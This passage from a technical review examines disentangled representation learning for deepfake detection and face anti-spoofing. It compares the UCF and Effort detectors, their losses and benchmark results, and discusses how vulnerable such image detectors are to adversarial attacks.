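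Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Suppose an animal's head and its body are each enough to tell a cow from a camel. A classifier that uses only the head can reach the lowest possible loss, so training doesn't push it to use the body too. An attacker could then turn nearly all of a cow into a camel while preserving the few details that the classifier uses.

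### Moving class information into the logits

Write $c$ for the logits and $s$ for the remaining outputs. An invertible network loses nothing, so the two parts together contain all the information that the image has about the label:

$$I(y; x) = I(y; c) + I(y; s|c) = I(y; s) + I(y; c|s).$$

Ordinary training only raises $I(y; c)$. The proposed *independence cross-entropy* also lowers $I(y; s)$, by training a second classifier $q_\phi$ to predict the label from $s$ while the network tries to prevent this:

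$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y|c) + \log q_\phi(y|s)\right].$$

This is close to the adversarial training that Hadad and colleagues used, but it relies on invertibility instead of a reconstruction loss. Because the network can't discard information, any information it removes from $s$ has to go into $c$. In the example, the logits would have to reflect the body as well as the head.

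Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if $I(y; s)$ reaches zero in training, the logits stay as informative about the label on manipulated images as the original images were. They also report that the loss works well in practice. The proof needs two assumptions about the manipulation:

- It doesn't add class information to $s$, so $I(y; s)$ stays at zero and all the label information is in $I(y; c|s)$.
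- Knowing $s$ doesn't make $c$ more informative, so $I(y; c|s) \leq I(y; c)$. This rules out cases in which only the combination of $c$ and $s$ reveals the class.

An attacker doesn't have to respect either assumption. They could also use the same manipulation on any class information in $s$ that the second classifier fails to find.

Robustness to small perturbations doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded attacks were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers, even within the perturbation budget. If changes within the budget can turn a 3 into something people read as an 8, a classifier that still outputs "3" is robust by the usual definition but wrong.

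AdvMix carries a similar risk, because it trains a classifier to ignore everything in the style code. If hair colour were the label, this would remove the evidence the classifier needs. The higher clean accuracy on all four CelebA attributes suggests that the classifier lost little useful evidence there, but a task that depends on colour would need a different division of the code.

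## Separating forgery traces from face content

In forgery detection, the label is "genuine" or "forged", so the person's identity, their expression and the image background become semantic factors. The class factor consists of the traces that a forgery program leaves, such as a faint boundary around a swapped face. These traces can be much smaller than the difference between two people, so a detector can easily learn the semantic factors instead.

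Such a detector has to recognise forgeries made by programs absent from its training data. It may also have to withstand an attacker who alters a finished forgery to escape detection. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other, and most published results cover only forgeries from new programs.

### Why ordinary detectors fail on new forgeries

The usual training set, FaceForensics++, contains 1,000 genuine videos and the forgeries that four programs made from them. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (*UCF*, 2023) trained an ordinary image classifier, Xception, on this set. The classifier's AUC was 0.986 on FaceForensics++ but only 0.672 on Celeb-DF, a set of face swaps from another source.

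They blame two kinds of overfitting. A detector may rely on content, such as faces or backgrounds that happen to accompany one label in training. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) cites evidence that many detectors learn facial identities instead of signs of manipulation. A detector may also rely on traces specific to one forgery program. These traces predict forgery in the training set, but other programs may not leave them.

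In *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed the effect of program-specific traces when training the Xception network. Early in training, its loss on genuine images was about 100 times its loss on forged ones. The network had quickly learned the few traces in the training set, and its features grouped unseen forgeries with genuine images. Once the known traces identify every training forgery, learning others does little to reduce the loss.

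### UCF's three codes

UCF, short for "Uncovering Common Features", encodes a face as content $c$, a method-specific trace $f^s$ and a common trace $f^c$. Content is the semantic factor. Both traces predict the label, so UCF in effect splits the class factor in two and uses only the common part for detection.

Each training step takes a forged image $x_0$ and a genuine image $x_1$. The networks minimise

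$$L = L_{\mathrm{common}} + 0.1\,L_{\mathrm{specific}} + 0.3\,L_{\mathrm{rec}} + 0.05\,L_{\mathrm{con}}.$$

- $L_{\mathrm{common}}$ is the cross-entropy of a classifier that predicts "genuine" or "forged" from $f^c$.
- $L_{\mathrm{specific}}$ is the cross-entropy of another classifier, which predicts from $f^s$ which program made the forgery.
- $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ measures how well a decoder rebuilds each image, both from its own codes and after the two images exchange traces.
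- $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ is a contrastive loss, which pulls similar codes together and pushes dissimilar ones apart.

For a code $a$, a similar code $p$ and a dissimilar code $n$, the contrastive loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = \max\left(\|a - p\|_2 - \|a - n\|_2 + 3,\; 0\right).$$

If the common traces of two genuine images are 1 apart, the loss reaches zero only when the forged image's trace is at least 4 away from the anchor $a$. Images count as "similar" for common traces if they have the same label, whichever program made the forgery, and for specific traces if they come from the same program.

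The contrastive loss should therefore remove differences between programs from $f^c$, but no adversary is trained to predict the program or the person from that code. The evidence for the split is two-dimensional plots and decoded faces, which can't rule out leakage as well as a probe could.

### A problem with the swapped reconstruction

Code swapping normally teaches a decoder that each code controls a different part of the image. UCF's version works differently. With $f_i$ for both traces of image $i$ and $D$ for the decoder, the swapped part of the reconstruction loss is

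$$\|x_0 - D(f_1, c_0)\|_1 + \|x_1 - D(f_0, c_1)\|_1.$$

The first term combines the forged image's content $c_0$ with the genuine image's traces $f_1$, but the target is still the forged image. To reproduce it exactly, the decoder would have to get the signs of forgery from $c_0$, because $f_1$ has none. The loss therefore encourages the class factor to leak into the content.

The harm may be small in practice, since faint traces contribute little to pixel error. The term also helps by stopping the decoder from taking identity or background from the traces, which come from the wrong image. But it allows the kind of leakage that Jha and colleagues warned about.

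### Where UCF's improvement comes from

The table shows the AUC after training on FaceForensics++ and testing on three other datasets. DFD and DFDC are also collections of manipulated face videos.

| Version | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.672 | 0.727 | 0.651 |
| With content separated from traces | 0.785 | 0.933 | 0.772 |
| With common and specific traces separated too | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.785 |
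| Full UCF, with the contrastive loss | 0.824 | 0.945 | 0.805 |

The basic framework, which separates content from traces, accounted for 0.147 of the 0.175 rise in average AUC. UCF's distinctive idea, separating common from specific traces, added the remaining 0.028. A detector that used only the specific traces scored 0.681 on Celeb-DF, barely better than Xception, which supports the view that such traces don't generalize.

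UCF helped less when it started from a better network. With Xception, it raised the average AUC over four test sets from 0.683 to 0.852. With ConvNeXt, a newer network, it raised the average from 0.808 to 0.866, about a third of the gain with Xception.

UCF also needs to train on enough forgery programs to learn what they have in common. When Yan, Zhang and colleagues trained on all four programs, UCF averaged 0.858, compared with 0.819 for SPSL, a detector that analyses image frequencies. When they left out one program at a time, both detectors averaged about 0.82. A trace common to three or four programs may be missing from another.

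### Printed photos and replayed videos

Face anti-spoofing protects face recognition from someone who holds a printed photo or a screen up to the camera. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Face Anti-Spoofing via Disentangled Representation Learning*, divide an image into liveness features $L$, the class factor, and content $C$, which includes identity, lighting and background. They exchange the liveness features of a live image $A$ and a spoof $B$:

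$$A_b = \mathrm{Dec}(C_A, L_B), \qquad B_a = \mathrm{Dec}(C_B, L_A).$$

Unlike UCF, they expect the exchange to change the label, so $A_b$ should look like a spoof of the person in $A$. No photograph of that spoof exists, so training relies on indirect checks:

- A frozen network estimates depth from the decoded image. A live face should produce a normal depth map, while a flat photo or screen should produce zeros.
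- A texture network receives only $L$ and has to output a texture map for live faces and zeros for spoofs.
- Two discriminators check whether the decoded images look real.
- The encoder processes the decoded images again and has to recover the codes that produced them.

The final score averages the strength of the texture and depth maps. But the depth network takes the camera image, not $L$, so half of the score doesn't use the split. In one test on the Oulu-NPU dataset, the error rate was 1.56% with the texture map alone, 1.67% with the depth map alone and 1.25% with both.

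Errors were far higher on other datasets. The table gives the half total error rate, which is the average of the share of spoofs accepted and the share of live faces rejected. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Trained on CASIA-MFSD, tested on Replay-Attack | Trained on Replay-Attack, tested on CASIA-MFSD |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary supervision | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| BASN | 23.6% | 29.9% |
| Liveness and content separated | 22.4% | 30.3% |

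The split was 1.2 points better than the best earlier method in one direction but 1.9 points worse in the other, which is weak support for the claim that disentanglement improves generalisation.

Leakage may be part of the reason. In a plot by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, the liveness features of spoofs clustered by capture device, while those of live faces did not. The class factor seems to contain traces of particular recording conditions, much like the program-specific traces that UCF tries to discard. According to *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025), later methods shuffle styles between images, disrupt the face's structure or force spoof and identity features to be orthogonal.

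### Effort: adding forgery cues to a pretrained network

Effort, the detector of Yan, Wang and colleagues, starts from CLIP, which already represents many kinds of image content. Ordinary fine-tuning could overwrite that knowledge with the few forgery traces in the training set. Effort prevents this with a singular value decomposition, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts in order of size:

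$$W = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top}_{\text{frozen}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=r+1}^{n} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top}_{\text{trained}}.$$

The vectors $u_i$ are orthogonal to one another, as are the vectors $v_i$. One penalty keeps them orthogonal during training, and another keeps the overall size of the matrix unchanged. Effort applies this to the attention layers and usually trains only the smallest part of each matrix, which leaves about 0.19 million trainable parameters in a network of 307 million.

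Orthogonal weight directions don't make the resulting features independent. For example, if every point has coordinates $(t, t)$, the axes are perpendicular, but each coordinate determines the other. Later layers can also mix the two parts. Effort therefore isn't disentangled in the sense of $I(s; y) = 0$.

Its classifier uses the complete features, including the semantic factors, so that it can compare a fake dog with real dogs instead of with real images in general. UCF takes the opposite approach and tries to remove content before classifying an image.

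Much of the gain over full fine-tuning comes from training only a small part of the weights. Fully fine-tuned CLIP had an average AUC of 0.859 on Celeb-DF and forgeries from the program SimSwap. The decomposition alone raised this to 0.925, and adding the two penalties raised it to 0.941.

LoRA is a closer comparison because this common method also learns small updates, though it doesn't enforce orthogonality. On images from 19 generators and other sources, Effort had 95.2% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for the best LoRA version and 86.2% for full fine-tuning.

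Yan, Wang and colleagues attribute Effort's advantage to the knowledge it preserves, which they measure by counting the directions needed to explain most of the variation in the features. On faces, the count was 160 before training, 159 after training with Effort and 137 with LoRA. On general images, it fell from 479 to 316 with Effort and 304 with LoRA, so preservation explains less of Effort's advantage there.

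### Retests on current forgeries

*Media Intelligence Platform* compared 19 detectors on 1,000 videos, 100 from each of ten datasets. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 271 genuine videos of people speaking and 2,420 videos generated entirely by recent models. *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026) also tested Effort on recent generators. The table gives AUCs, with a dash where a study did not report UCF.

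| Test | UCF | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Seven face-forgery datasets, Yan, Wang and colleagues | 0.785 | 0.917 |
| Eight newer face-swapping programs, Yan, Wang and colleagues | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| Videos from ten datasets, *Media Intelligence Platform* | 0.864 | 0.928 |
| Fully generated videos, Shykula and colleagues | – | 0.440 |
| Recent generators, *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* | – | 0.372 |

Effort is clearly better than UCF on these face-forgery tests, but it does worse than chance on videos from recent generators. A fully generated video has no face pasted into real footage, so the traces found in FaceForensics++ may be absent. Their absence would explain an AUC near 0.5, but not Effort's AUC of 0.136 on videos from Grok Imagine 1.0, which means it usually rated a generated video as more genuine than a real one. Perhaps compression and camera noise in real footage resemble face-swapping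 traces more than clean generated video does.

Old training data seems to cause much of the failure. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE, the best detector in their comparison, on videos from one recent generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. The detector's AUC on Grok Imagine rose from 0.665 to 0.968. But training on LTX 2.3 instead lowered the average AUC over all generators from 0.760 to 0.723.

In *Harnessing CLIP and DINO*, Effort's AUC rose from 0.372 to 0.830 with five forged samples per generator and to 0.985 with 100. Its pretrained features evidently contain enough information to recognise the new forgeries, but the cues it learned from old face swaps don't identify them.

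Effort's lead over UCF also depends on the kind of face forgery. In *RLDF* (2026), the two scored within 0.01 of each other on both measures when forgeries altered only part of a face, but Effort led by 0.11 to 0.19 on the other two test protocols.

A forgery program's settings may also affect detection. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested UCF on live face swaps while people followed instructions. Against the program FaceFusion, UCF's AUC was 0.910 when people held still and 0.840 when something covered part of the face. FaceFusion was using a mask that preserves objects in front of the face, which may explain why covering the face did not make the swap easier to detect. The study did not repeat the test without the mask, so the cause remains uncertain.

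### Generalising does not imply resistance to attack

Suppose every forgery program left the same faint pattern, changing each pixel by 2/255. A detector that measured this pattern would recognise forgeries from every program, including new ones. An attacker could defeat the detector by subtracting the pattern, a perturbation with an L∞ norm of only 2/255. Ilyas and colleagues would call the pattern a useful but non-robust feature.

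UCF's design offers no obvious protection against adversarial manipulation. It doesn't use the content code or the decoder at detection time, so unlike DRR, it doesn't check whether the codes fit the image. An attacker only has to move $f^c$ to the genuine side of the classifier's boundary. Effort also has no separate check for tampering.

The main experiments on UCF don't include an attacker who perturbs forgeries. The main experiments on Effort include block-shaped distortions, contrast changes and JPEG compression, but none of these is chosen to mislead the detector. The anti-spoofing literature calls printed photos and replayed videos "presentation attacks", but Zhang, Yao and colleagues used fixed collections that nobody had adapted to their detector. A review, *Unmasking Synthetic Realities in Generative AI* (2025), finds the same gap in the testing of many proposed deepfake detectors.

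### What attacks on other detectors suggest

Other forgery detectors have failed badly under white-box attacks. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), two attacks on 60 detector configurations succeeded 99.78% and 99.96% of the time on average. Expecting UCF and Effort to do better would require strong evidence, which their cross-dataset AUCs don't provide.

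The same study found that attacks built for one detector seldom worked on another, so keeping a detector secret may help, but this protection is unreliable. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) reports that in *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of generated images, attacks built on several detectors transferred to others about as well as white-box attacks succeed. Effort may be especially exposed because an attacker can download CLIP and build a similar detector. The two detectors would share over 99.9% of the original network's parameters before fine-tuning, but whether attacks would transfer between them needs testing.

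Attacks can also transfer between detectors that share a detection principle. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) studies detectors that treat a low autoencoder reconstruction error as a sign that an image was generated. Imperceptible changes to fake images raised this error, so the detectors classified them as real. The altered images also fooled other reconstruction-based detectors, even after ordinary image degradation. UCF and Effort work differently, so these results are evidence about a related risk, not a direct test of either method.

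Adversarial training could help, but its benefit may not extend to new forgeries. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) found that small perturbations easily fooled advanced detectors of generated faces, and that adversarial training made detectors more robust when the training and test images came from the same distribution. A useful test of UCF or Effort would therefore attack forgeries made by programs absent from the training data. The attack would have full access to the detector's gradients, and the detection threshold would be set to pass, say, 95% of genuine images. The test would report the share of forgeries that escape detection before and after the attack, so that failures to generalise don't count as successful attacks.
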